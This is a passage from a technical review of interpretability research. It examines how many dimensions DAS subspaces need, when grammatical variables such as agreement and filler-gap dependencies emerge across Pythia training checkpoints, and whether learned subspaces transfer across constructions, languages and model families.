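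A decline at rank 32 might be more informative if the swap had to leave other variables unchanged, as in the multiple-choice tasks of Mueller and colleagues. A large subspace could capture the letter of an option along with its position. But a wide state should still have enough directions that don't affect other variables to fill 32 dimensions, so the decline would probably reflect a training failure there too. The evidence for low rank in these models is the high scores at ranks 1 to 5, which do not depend on the result at rank 32.

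### Variables with more than two values

A variable that can take m values needs at most m − 1 dimensions to capture the model's average state for each value. The averages for two values lie on a line, and those for three lie in a plane. A variable may need fewer dimensions, because a model could place many values along one line or, as with the days of the week, around a circle.

A single direction can fail with just two pairs of inputs. Suppose the state changes by (1, 0) in one pair and by (0, 1) in the other, and in each pair the output depends only on the dimension that changed. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on both pairs. Swapping along a direction at an angle φ to the first axis has an effect of cos²φ on the first pair and sin²φ on the second. These sum to 1, so the average effect is ½ for every φ. Swapping both dimensions restores the full effect.

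Tanyel and Ayvaz found that one dimension was too few to reproduce the total effect when models predicted which of twenty named people receives an object. At the last state, DAS at rank one had 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect, depending on the model. Even the best single direction they could find stayed below the total effect in every model. At rank 16, DAS had 1.13 to 1.60 times the total effect. Someone who fixed the rank at one would have concluded that all of these models represent the name weakly.

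Tasks with more possible answers do not always require more dimensions. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested 21 other tasks per model with more than two answers, including number agreement with several different verbs. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 changed the typical effect of DAS on new pairs by at most 0.02 times the total effect. For agreement, the required rank seems to depend on the variable having two values, rather than on the number of possible verbs. This is better evidence for a one-dimensional variable than success with a single pair of answers, although it too comes from the last state.

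The same tasks show why rank needs testing on new pairs. The theoretical maximum computed on the test pairs themselves grew from rank 1 to rank 16 by 0.36 to 1.74 times the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead chose the best subspace on the training pairs, the extra dimensions added almost nothing on the test pairs. Scoring subspaces on the same pairs used to choose them could have made the variable appear to need extra dimensions.

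Work on arithmetic has used much larger subspaces. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They then searched each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of two of them and the total. They ran DAS on all six token positions at once, with subspaces of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions.

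The three ranks gave similar results. Swapping the separate numbers was accurate up to layer 4, and swapping the total was accurate at every layer. Swapping the sum of the first two numbers was only partly accurate in the layers between, even with 256 dimensions. Pîslar and colleagues take this to mean that the model is at different stages of the addition for different inputs, in which case the simple account is only partly right and a larger subspace does not help.

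Pîslar and colleagues tried nothing smaller than 64 dimensions, so these results do not show that addition needs that many. The total can take 28 values, from 3 to 30, so the average states for each total vary along at most 27 dimensions. The search covered six positions with 768 numbers each, so 64 dimensions are only 1.4% of the space, a smaller share than Boundless DAS assigned to a yes-or-no variable in Alpaca.

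### What a successful subspace leaves out

None of these sweeps tests whether a subspace is complete. For DAS trained with cross-entropy, Tanyel and Ayvaz's additivity result suggests that the direction found at the last state is usually incomplete. Swapping that direction typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, so swapping everything else would, to first order, have −0.64 to −2.00 times the total effect. If the direction were complete, swapping everything else would have an effect close to zero.

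More than one direction can meet this condition, so knowing that one dimension is enough does not settle which dimension carries the variable. In tasks with two answers, swapping along the average change of the state has the same average effect as patching the whole state, and so does swapping along the direction that the model reads. In both cases, the effects of everything outside the direction add up to zero. Yet the two directions were typically about 80 degrees apart.

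Steele and colleagues found that a model can also use the same information through separate subspaces. They gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's color and a rule that sends blue and green items to Anna and red and brown items to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported color always changed it but never changed the recipient. Another subspace, trained to change the recipient, always did so but changed the reported color only 32% of the time.

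The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for the color also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Some of the separation may come from how DAS is trained, because it learns to produce particular answers, and color words and names have different output vectors. Even so, the subspace that controlled what Qwen reported did not contain everything the model used to apply the rule.

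Cho and colleagues erased the correctness direction from the states of five models, after which a linear probe could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.48 to 0.51). But they point out that removing one direction is always enough to make a linear probe fail for a yes-or-no concept. The result would be the same if the model used eight dimensions, so this test cannot bound the variable's rank.

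### Whether models agree on the number

Some of the broadest comparisons provide no evidence on this question, because Arora and colleagues and Boguraev and colleagues used only rank one. A model that needed four dimensions might have scored lower at rank one than a model that needed one, but so might a model that was worse at the task.

The sweeps support the low-rank hypothesis in its relative form, since each variable the researchers could locate fitted into 10% of the state or less, and often into a few dimensions. The sweeps do not establish that the number of dimensions is the same across models. The three models that Steele and colleagues compared all have about three billion parameters, so they cannot show whether rank stays constant as width grows. Cho and colleagues report best ranks for a wider range of model sizes, but these are too noisy to answer the question.

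A fairer comparison would use a variable with many values, at a middle layer where whole-state patching has a clear effect, and repeat the sweep from several random starts. Training DAS to match whole-state patching instead of maximizing the answer's probability would help avoid mistaking a direction with an inflated effect for a sufficient one. The smallest rank that reproduces the whole-state effect on new inputs could then be used to estimate how many dimensions the variable needs in each model.

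The clearest sign so far that families differ comes from subspaces that must work for several contexts at once. Steele and colleagues found that their control weakened at rank two in Qwen and Pythia but not in Falcon3, although one dimension had been enough for a single context in both Pythia and Falcon3. Chughtai and colleagues had found a larger difference in small networks, where the same algorithm used different numbers of dimensions depending on the random seed.

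## When variables emerge during pretraining

In the small networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the random seed also affected the order in which representations appeared. Under the convergence view, language models should instead acquire the same variables in the same order and at the same point in training. To test this, researchers repeat a search on checkpoints from one training run, usually of a Pythia model.

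Each Pythia checkpoint has a step number. One step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (van der Wal, Lesci et al., *PolyPythias*, 2025), or about 2.1 million tokens.

| Step | Tokens so far | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2.1% |
| 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7.0% |
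| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

If a swap fails at step 1,000 and works at step 2,000, the next public checkpoint, the model could have acquired the variable at any point in the 2.1 billion tokens between them.

### Stages and steady growth in Pythia 1B

Arora and colleagues repeated their rank-one DAS searches on checkpoints of Pythia 1B for two tasks. The error in their released code affects neither task. In the first, the model should continue "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" with "any", and the same sentence beginning with "The" with "some". At step 1,000, the swap had an effect at "No" in every layer except the last, and at the main verb "landed", where the model predicts the next word. By step 2,000, the auxiliary verb "has" had become important in the middle layers, and the effect at "No" was limited to the early layers. By step 3,000, the swap also had an effect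 at "that".

The second task took longer to learn. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" should end there, but with "that" instead of "who", it should continue with "him". At step 2,000, the swap worked at "who", at the "the" that follows it and at the final word. It worked at the main verb, "forged", only after step 10,000.

In both tasks, the model seems to move information directly from the word that differs to the end of the sentence at first, and to route it through intermediate positions later in training. Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms form in discrete stages rather than gradually. Directions from linear classifiers had smaller effects than those from DAS but mostly identified the same words, so the evidence for this sequence does not come from DAS alone.

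The earliest stage is the least informative, because every possible route includes the word that differs and the last word. The effect at "No" in the later layers needs checking against whole-state patching, which does not reproduce that effect in the finished model. The stops at "has" and "that" are better evidence that the model learned a route.

Kumon and Yanaka patched whole states in the same model at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. They compared embedded questions, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", with pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the dancer is listening to", which should continue with "is". Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in a corpus of English web text. The scores for both constructions grew steadily, and faster in the early layers than in the later ones. Embedded questions had nearly reached their final scores by step 4,000, but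 pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000.

Kumon and Yanaka attribute the difference to frequency. This is plausible, and they report the same trend in other constructions, but pseudo-clefts also differ from embedded questions in word order and in the answer they require. Kumon and Yanaka tested only one later checkpoint, the last one, so pseudo-clefts could have matured at any point in the final 279 billion tokens.

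### Whether the two descriptions conflict

The measure does not explain the disagreement, because Kumon and Yanaka prove that their version of the log odds-ratio equals the one in *CausalGym* for filler-gap sentences, as long as the test set contains each pair in both directions. The two studies do use different sentences and search methods. In describing the maps, Arora and colleagues focus on which words and layers have an effect, while Kumon and Yanaka focus on how large the effects are. The word "has" could become part of the route between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and its effect could then keep growing for thousands of steps.

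The spacing of the checkpoints can make smooth growth look like a jump. Suppose the effect at "has" follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 8% of its final size at step 1,000 and 92% at step 2,000. A researcher with only these two checkpoints would see the word change from unimportant to important. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the same growth would look gradual.

Sudden changes can also look gradual. If ten attention heads each start working suddenly, but at different times, their combined effect on the residual stream rises in small steps that look like steady growth. Kumon and Yanaka found that the scores of attention heads rose earlier than those of the residual stream, but six checkpoints are too few to tell whether any head changed suddenly.

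Scores can also grow because the model becomes more confident. Suppose patching one location always produces half of the total effect. If the total effect grows from 2 to 8 during training, the score at that location grows from 1 to 4, even though its share stays the same. Both studies plot raw scores. Dividing each score by the total effect at the same checkpoint would distinguish a change in how the model computes the answer from an increase in its confidence.

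The evidence therefore supports a sequence of changes in the route, but does not show that each one was abrupt. For negation, the important changes occur between steps 512 and 3,000, where Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to tell.

### A model trained on child-scale text

*Filling in the Mechanisms*, by Desai and Nair, applies DAS to checkpoints of a model trained on much less text. The model is the size of GPT-2 and was trained on the BabyLM challenge corpus, which includes speech to children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. In one task, the model should predict a question mark after "Who did the teacher like" but "him" after a version without "who". Desai and Nair trained a direction for each of 12 layers and six word positions, at 19 checkpoints between 1 million and 100 million tokens, and repeated every search with at least six random seeds.

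The score at the best location rose from about 0.8 at 1 million tokens to about 3 at 10 million. It passed 8 after about 50 million tokens and reached 10.6 at 100 million. For topicalization, as in "This robot, the student made", it reached 9.8. For both scores, Desai and Nair tested directions on the construction used to train them. Training then continued for nine more passes through the same corpus, and the scores kept rising until they began leveling off at 500 to 700 million tokens.

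Desai and Nair treat scores of 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate structure and scores above 8 as strong. On this basis, they argue that the model learns the dependency too late to resemble a child. Children are sensitive to such dependencies by about 18 months, but the model's effects were still weak at 10 million tokens, roughly what a child hears by age two to five.

The thresholds come from the *CausalGym* scores for Pythia, which are averages over layers, while Desai and Nair report the highest score at any layer. A four-layer model with best scores of 2, 4, 9 and 5 across its layers would count as moderate by its average of 5 but strong by its maximum of 9.

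The thresholds also depend on the task and the search settings. On sentences like "I know what the uncle grabbed", the closest *CausalGym* task, the average score over layers is already 5.72 in the 14M model and 8.87 in the 31M model, so a score above 8 does not indicate a large or capable model. When Arora and colleagues tuned DAS on the 14M model, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 increased the overall score from 1.6 to 3.9. Desai and Nair trained each direction on 2,000 pairs instead of 400 after finding that smaller amounts gave lower scores in their model. They chose this amount at the 100-million-token checkpoint, and it may suit earlier checkpoints less well.

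The mismatch affects only part of their argument. An average is never higher than the maximum, so a model that scores 3 at its best location would score at most 3 by the *CausalGym* method, which averages over layers. The effects at 10 million tokens are therefore weak on either measure. The claim that they are strong after 50 million tokens is less certain, because the average would reach 8 later, or not at all.

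### The baseline at each checkpoint

Desai and Nair also don't report a score for an untrained copy of the model. Since DAS can have an effect in an untrained network, when a score crosses a threshold depends partly on where it started. Suppose the scores of two models rise by one point per billion tokens, one from 0.5 and the other from 2.5. With a threshold of 3, the variable seems to emerge after 2.5 billion tokens in the first model and 0.5 billion in the second, although both learned at the same rate.

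Comparing the timing in two models therefore requires each model's score before training. The low score at 1 million tokens suggests that the BabyLM model's starting score was low, at least for this task. But later scores could still partly reflect the flexibility of the search, because DAS may also get better at forcing arbitrary answers as a model learns to pass information between words. Measuring this effect would require a control task at every checkpoint.

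The first-order formula of Tanyel and Ayvaz helps explain why early DAS scores are hard to interpret. Suppose the difference between two states is (0, 2), while the answer depends only on the first number, with a gradient of (1, 0). Patching the whole state has no effect, because the states differ only in the second number. Swapping only the component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) has an effect of 1. A model that distinguishes two inputs but does not yet use the difference can therefore have a positive DAS score. Dating the variable by that score would place it too early, an error that whole-state patching would avoid.

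### An output layer that is still learning

All of these scores depend on the word vectors in the model's output layer. The model has to learn these vectors too, so it might represent a variable before its answers show it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Pythia and OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The output layer was tracked with a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but fits one set of features to many checkpoints at once. Each feature can therefore be followed across checkpoints to see when it grows, changes direction or fades. In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the output layer changed most between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, it changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, about 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but these changes were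 not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

In the 6.9B Pythia model, a linear probe could read the subject's number from the final state almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's choice between the singular and plural verb was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens also stayed near chance, so the first probe was using something the model had computed.

He and colleagues also decoded the step-512 states with the output layers of other intermediate checkpoints, and none did better than chance, so the states must also have had to change before any of these layers could use them. At step 1,000 in Pythia 1B, however, the final output layer raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%. When He and colleagues rotated it to match the step-1,000 output layer as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, so the gain depended on the final layer's orientation.

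A training experiment provides more direct evidence that the output layer affects timing. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights and changed only how fast the output layer learned. Its features typically peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate and step 32 at four times the normal rate. By step 1,024, or step 2,048 with the slowest output layer, the models' answers had caught up with what a probe could read about how common the next word is, a simple property. The final losses were nearly the same. He and colleagues trained each version only once. The effect may be smaller in larger models, because the output layer holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B.

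A low swap score at an early checkpoint may therefore mean that the model lacks the variable, or that it has the variable but does not yet connect it to the right words. Step 1,000 is the earliest trained checkpoint at which either study of Pythia 1B reports a mechanism, and it falls within the period when the output layer is changing fastest. Those changes could explain part of the general rise in scores between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They are less likely to explain the change in the negation map, where "has" gained influence while "No" lost it in the later layers.

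### Changes after the model has learned the task

A variable can have the same effect on the answer at two checkpoints even if the model computes it differently. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give evidence for this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. At each of the 154 Pythia checkpoints, they looked for the smallest circuit of attention heads, MLPs and connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. They searched for circuits on four tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only performance in models with up to 12 billion.

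Apart from the weakest model, most sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens. The heads that the tasks rely on also appeared at similar times. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and heads that copy a name to the output formed between 2 and 8 billion. On the task of naming who received an object, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned only about as fast as the 160M model.

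The individual heads were less stable than the task performance. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model maintained its performance. To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the name task. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. At every checkpoint they tested after the circuit had formed, each step generally accounted for more than half of the effect that could pass through it, and the last step for more than 70%. They found the same pattern in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences in which heads took part.

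A map made at one checkpoint may not hold at another, because the heads that supply a variable can change during training. If a head in layer 4 supplies a variable at 20 billion tokens and a head in layer 8 supplies it at 40 billion, a search at layer 6 could succeed at the first checkpoint and fail at the second. The variable would seem to have disappeared or moved deeper, although the model still performs the same steps. Two models might also differ in the depth at which a variable is found only because they are at different points in this change.

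Tigges and colleagues studied only Pythia and chose tasks that small models can learn. They suggest that models may learn tasks in order of how often they are useful. This would help explain the similar timing across Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. Kumon and Yanaka's comparison of common and rare constructions fits this idea. If the idea is right, models trained on other text should acquire some variables earlier or later.

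The features that contribute to a correct answer also continue to change. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) fits crosscoders to the middle-layer states of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about one billion parameters. It estimates how much each feature contributes to correct subject-verb agreement at different checkpoints. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion and then stayed level. Agreement with irregular plurals improved earlier than agreement across an intervening clause.

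Many of the important features kept changing as pretraining continued. At 1 billion tokens, the model relied heavily on features for particular words and word endings, such as the noun "woman" or the ending "-ists". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 68% of its combined effect at 4 billion tokens and 30% at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. In BLOOM, languages written in the Latin script shared more of their agreement features at the last checkpoint than at 55 billion tokens, although accuracy was about the same at both checkpoints.

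Bayazit and colleagues interpreted the features by hand and estimated their effects from gradients, so individual labels and percentages are uncertain. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that representations change while accuracy does not. They trained classifiers for seven linguistic tasks at checkpoints throughout pretraining and measured the angle between the subspaces the classifiers used at successive checkpoints. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then fell to about 20 degrees by the end. Some of this angle may be noise from retraining the classifier, but a subspace found early in pretraining is unlikely to be exactly the one the finished model uses.

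### Tokens, updates and fractions of training

Researchers can measure when a variable emerges by the number of tokens the model has read, the number of updates to its weights or the fraction of training completed. The choice does not affect comparisons between Pythia models of different sizes, because they were all trained with the same batch size and number of steps. For the same reason, results from Pythia alone cannot show which measure best predicts when a variable will emerge in another family.

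When training setups differ, which model appears to learn faster can depend on whether training is measured in tokens, as a fraction of the full run, or in updates. The filler-gap route in Pythia 1B is visible at 4.2 billion tokens, while the smaller BabyLM model has a large DAS effect after 50 to 100 million, so the BabyLM model is at least 40 times as fast by tokens. But it is slower by fraction, because 50 to 100 million tokens are 5% to 10% of its training, counting all ten passes through its corpus, compared with 1.4% for Pythia. The comparison by updates depends on batch size. If each batch had 32,000 tokens, a model would make about 3,100 updates on 100 million tokens, more than the 2,000 that Pythia makes on 4.2 billion.

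The three models in *Crosscoding Through Time* differ in a similar way. The table shows when their accuracy on subject-verb agreement levels off.

| Model | Tokens when accuracy levels off | Tokens at the last checkpoint studied | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4 billion | 286 billion | 1.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 33 billion | 3 trillion | 1.1% |
| BLOOM 1B | 55 billion | 341 billion | 16% |

Variables emerge at nearly the same fraction of training in Pythia and OLMo, but at token counts that differ by a factor of eight. For the first clear rise in accuracy, however, OLMo and BLOOM are closer in tokens than in fraction of training. The rise comes at about 2 billion tokens in OLMo and 6 billion in BLOOM, a factor of three apart, while the fractions differ by a factor of 26. BLOOM's test was also multilingual, so part of its delay may reflect languages that take longer to learn.

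Fractions are the least reliable of the three for early events. If EleutherAI had planned to train Pythia for twice as many steps, an event at step 2,000 would have moved from 1.4% of training to 0.7%, even if the model had developed identically up to that point. Fractions do partly indicate the learning rate, which usually rises during a short warmup and then falls over the rest of training. Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, within the period when the output layer changes most. But when He and colleagues halved the warmup in their small model, its output features still typically peaked at the same step.

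Token counts are more useful if exposure to examples limits learning, and update counts are more useful if the limit is how far the weights can move. The BabyLM model's second hundred million tokens contain no new sentences, so its token count overstates how much new text it saw. A comparison across families should therefore report all three numbers and the amount of text that was new to the model.

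### Repeated training runs

The DAS and patching results for Pythia 1B come from a single training run, so they cannot show whether another seed would produce the same sequence. Van der Wal and colleagues made this question easier to study by training nine more runs of each Pythia size from 14 to 410 million parameters. The new runs use the same text but start from different weights and batch the documents differently.

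Overall, timing was similar across the runs. Most of the improvement on multiple-choice tests came after step 1,000, and grammatical gender agreement began to develop between steps 100 and 1,000. In the same runs, Trott found that attention to the previous token rose at nearly the same time in every seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that attention heads that may help with ambiguous words began to form at similar times in the 14M and 410M models. These results support the convergence view's prediction about timing, but only for models with the same architecture and training text.

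Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of the same size agreed less in their answers later in training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed at about 0.7 around step 1,000, but only at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward. Early agreement may be high because models at that stage rely on simple word frequencies, which are the same in every run. The drop is still a counterexample to the idea that more training always brings models closer together.

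Two of the ten 410M runs had spikes in their training loss and ended with unusual accuracy on the tests. A checkpoint study of just one of these two could lead researchers to mistake a disturbance in that run for a general stage of learning. The 410M runs are the largest with repeated seeds, and they have all 154 checkpoints. Repeating the negation search on these runs, with whole-state patching and a control task at each checkpoint, would show whether "has" joins the route before "that" in all ten.

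## Whether a subspace learned in one setting works in another

In a transfer test, the experimenter trains a subspace in one setting, then swaps activations along it in another without further training. This is a stronger test of whether two variables are the same than matching layers or ranks, because the same directions must produce the expected change in both settings. It can distinguish variables that match in both layer and rank. For example, the number of a subject and the gender of a name each take two values, each fit into a rank-one swap, and can both be found in the middle layers of the same model, but there is no reason to expect a direction that turns "is" into "are" to also turn "he" into "she".

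The first-order formula for a swap, (w·a)(a·Δ), implies that a learned direction a transfers only if the states of the new sentences differ along a and the later layers respond to differences along it. If w and Δ both point along some direction b in the new setting, at an angle φ to a, swapping along a has cos²φ times the effect of swapping along b. That is 75% at 30 degrees, 50% at 45 degrees and 25% at 60 degrees. Two random directions in a state of 2,048 numbers are almost perpendicular, so transfer between them would average about 0.05%. Partial transfer therefore suggests that the directions overlap, although it could also mean that the learned direction works on some sentences and fails on others.

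Within one model, all settings share the same coordinates, so researchers can test the direction learned in each setting on every other setting and put the scores in a table. Rotating the model's internal state would rotate all the directions together and leave the scores unchanged, so researchers can compare the tables of two models even though they can't compare the directions. Similar tables mean that the models relate the settings in the same way. To show that two models have exchangeable subspaces, an experimenter has to move part of a state from one model into the other, which requires a map between their coordinates.

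### Seven constructions with a gap

The most detailed within-model test concerns filler-gap dependencies, in which an early phrase serves as the missing object of a later verb. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) compared seven constructions, including the embedded question "I know who the man liked", the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked" and the pseudo-cleft "Who the man liked was". Many linguists hold that such constructions share an underlying structure.

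They trained rank-one DAS directions in Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B on six constructions at a time and tested them on the seventh, at every layer and at each word from the filler onward. They used the best layer's result at each word as the score. In all three models, the held-out construction scored significantly higher than either of two controls at every word of the single-clause sentences.

One control was subject-verb agreement, as in "The boys that the man liked", which continues with "are". The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't. "Last night some man ran" can end there, while "Yesterday that boy liked" needs a word such as "him". This second control has the same answers as some of the filler-gap sentences, so a direction that only favored a period over "him" should have worked on it at the verb. It is less informative before the verb, because nothing earlier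 in the sentence determines the answer. The agreement sentences do differ early, but their answers are "is" and "are" rather than a period and "him". Neither control therefore fully rules out a direction that pushes the model toward particular answers at the early words.

The sentences also varied in animacy, meaning whether the missing object is a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). Boguraev and colleagues fitted a regression to each model's scores to get the average score for each kind of test. The table shows these averages as a share of the score on familiar constructions with the same animacy.

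| Test and word | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New construction, same animacy: filler | 49% | 46% | 41% |
| New construction, same animacy: "the" | 62% | 65% | 60% |
| New construction, same animacy: noun | 65% | 67% | 64% |
| New construction, same animacy: verb | 94% | 88% | 97% |
| Familiar construction, other animacy: filler | 29% | 26% | 27% |
| Familiar construction, other animacy: "the" | 64% | 64% | 66% |
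| Familiar construction, other animacy: noun | 53% | 57% | 55% |
| Familiar construction, other animacy: verb | 61% | 56% | 58% |

When the subspace is applied to a new construction, nearly all of its effect carries over at the verb and about half at the filler. The verb is the last word before the answer, so the transfer there could be due in large part to the constructions having the same answers. These shares barely change between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, which is good evidence that the three models relate these constructions in the same way, though this may not extend to models trained on different text.

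A learned direction usually transfers less well when "who" changes to "what" within a familiar construction than when the construction changes. This is unexpected if the direction represents an abstract variable such as "an object is missing", because animacy doesn't affect the grammar of the gap. Animacy does affect the filler, the typical verbs and the answer ("it" instead of "him"), so the directions seem to depend partly on particular words.

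In a second set of searches, Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction on a single construction. Transfer was stronger between constructions embedded under the same kind of phrase, and the effect was significant at every word in all three models. Rare constructions also tended to receive more transfer than common ones. Transfer was especially strong to pseudo-clefts, which appeared only six times in a corpus of 16,622 English sentences, compared with 308 embedded questions. The researchers suggest that pseudo-clefts are too rare for a model to learn a separate mechanism for them, so it reuses the one for questions.

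Frequency doesn't fully explain the transfer between constructions. Topicalization, as in "Actually, the boy the man liked", is equally rare, but little transferred to it. Relative clauses are the most common of the constructions, but little transferred from them. This may be because both share few grammatical features with the other constructions.

A longer sentence can also interrupt transfer. Directions trained on one-clause sentences worked on the first few words of sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", before anything distinguishes them from one-clause sentences. Their effect dropped at "said", then recovered gradually up to "liked". So even within one construction, a single direction per word did not work equally well for both sentence lengths.

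*Filling in the Mechanisms* repeated the test with two constructions, questions and topicalization, in the model trained on child-scale data. After 100 million tokens, directions trained on questions scored 6.21 on topicalization, 63% of the score for directions trained on topicalization itself. Directions trained on topicalization scored 7.82 on questions, 74% of the score for directions trained on questions. Desai and Nair had predicted better transfer from questions, the more common construction, to topicalization, but they found the reverse. The difference disappeared with further training.

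These shares are lower than those at the verb in Pythia, but the comparison is uneven because the Pythia directions were learned from six constructions and these from one. Desai and Nair also report no control task, so part of the 6.21 and 7.82 could come from the search rather than from shared structure.

### Where sharing stops

Kumon and Yanaka patched whole states, which requires no training, so their results independently support a shared filler-gap mechanism in Pythia 1B. The three attention heads described earlier had the largest effects in all seven constructions. But strengthening these heads also improved the model's judgments on other kinds of sentences, including those testing subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase or relative clause. The heads may therefore track grammatical dependencies in general, so the seven constructions could share these heads without sharing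 a variable specific to gaps.

The same method gave a different result for negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. Kumon and Yanaka compared eight such contexts, including negation, questions, conditionals and superlatives, and found no unified mechanism. After "No", some attention components contributed in earlier layers than in other contexts. In conditionals and superlatives, different heads and MLPs had the largest effects at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the model has to combine grammar with meaning to handle these items, and that how it combines them varies with the context.

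This is evidence against assuming that a linguistic category corresponds to one variable in the model. The contexts could still share a direction, however, since different heads can write to the same direction in the residual stream. Training a DAS direction on seven of the contexts and testing it on the eighth would test this, but Kumon and Yanaka used DAS only for the filler-gap constructions.

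Kumon and Yanaka used DAS to train directions on six constructions, as Boguraev and colleagues had, but with a larger vocabulary and several possible answers per construction. One test set used the same vocabulary as the training set, and another used entirely different words and a different sentence template. The directions failed to generalize to the second set, while whole-state patching gave consistent maps on both. Kumon and Yanaka present the scores as heat maps and give no overall figure for the drop. Other learning rates and training lengths led to largely the same results.

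Patching has an advantage in this comparison because it copies the state of the new source sentence, so nothing learned from the old sentences has to carry over. But patching's results were stable, which shows that Pythia 1B processes the new sentences in the same places as the old ones. The failure therefore lies in the learned direction, which must have captured something specific to its training sentences. The test changed both the words and the template, so it is unclear which caused the failure.

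Boguraev and colleagues changed the construction but kept the vocabulary similar, so their directions could depend on both grammar and familiar words. The large effect of animacy suggests that they did. Transfer to a held-out construction is therefore evidence of shared structure, but it doesn't show that the direction is independent of vocabulary.

### Fifteen languages in four models

When a direction learned in one language is tested in another, almost every word of the sentence changes. The multilingual study by Boguraev and colleagues tested directions this way for number agreement in 12 languages, pronoun gender in 13 and filler-gap dependencies in seven. It covered 15 languages overall, including English, Bulgarian, Farsi and Japanese. The four models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, which were built to be multilingual, and Llama-3.2 1B and 3B.

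One test checked whether a direction trained on "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" could change "è" to "sono" after an Italian subject. In every model and at every word position, this kind of transfer was significantly stronger than in two controls. The first used a task with unrelated answers, such as "dog" and "give". The second applied each direction to a different phenomenon, for example a number direction to the gender of pronouns. The low scores on the second control show that transfer tests can distinguish variables of the same rank.

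The sentences in different languages were close translations of one another, so a direction might link pairs such as "men" and "uomini" without representing grammatical number. Boguraev and colleagues argue against this because transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, which they would not expect if the direction only linked translated words. They also point out that transfer persisted when the answers changed, for example from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have".

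The test with new answers partly addresses the concern about vocabulary. For number agreement, transfer between languages stayed significantly above both controls. For filler-gap dependencies, it stayed above the control with other phenomena, but differed significantly from the control with unrelated answers only at the verb in three models and at the noun in Llama-3.2 1B. Boguraev and colleagues attribute the lack of significance elsewhere to the smaller number of languages and to the way they scaled the scores. They could not run the test for pronouns, which have no suitable alternatives.

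Testing on new answers also leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so this is a different test from the one DAS failed in Pythia 1B. Filler-gap dependencies are the weakest case in both studies. The evidence for a direction that does not depend on particular words is therefore much stronger for grammatical number than for filler-gap dependencies.

Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more between languages because they have less room for separate mechanisms, but found no significant main effect of model size at any of the nine positions. Size may still matter, because they tested only four models, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, which also differed in family and training data. The regression puts size and grammatical distance on a common scale, with estimates from −0.15 to 0.55 for size and from −0.32 to −1.04 for distance. Some size estimates are therefore as large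 in magnitude as significant distance estimates, but less certain.

Model size appeared to change the pattern of transfer. At three of the nine positions, all for agreement, grammatical distance reduced transfer more in the larger models. If this holds in more models, individual transfer scores would change with scale even if the average stayed the same.

Transfer between languages also follows a different pattern from transfer between English constructions. In mGPT, languages whose subspaces worked well in other languages also tended to be languages where subspaces learned elsewhere worked well, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.89 depending on the phenomenon. These languages were grammatically close to many others. The amount of training text in a language had little consistent relation to how well subspaces transferred from or to it, but this comparison covers only 7 to 13 languages per phenomenon.

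### Real and imagined contexts in three families

Steele and colleagues compared model families on a task outside grammar. Their prompts describe an object whose color differs between reality and another context. They trained a subspace to make the model give the color from one context, such as a painting, then tested it on others, such as a belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. For this test they used rank 8, although lower ranks were enough to control a single context.

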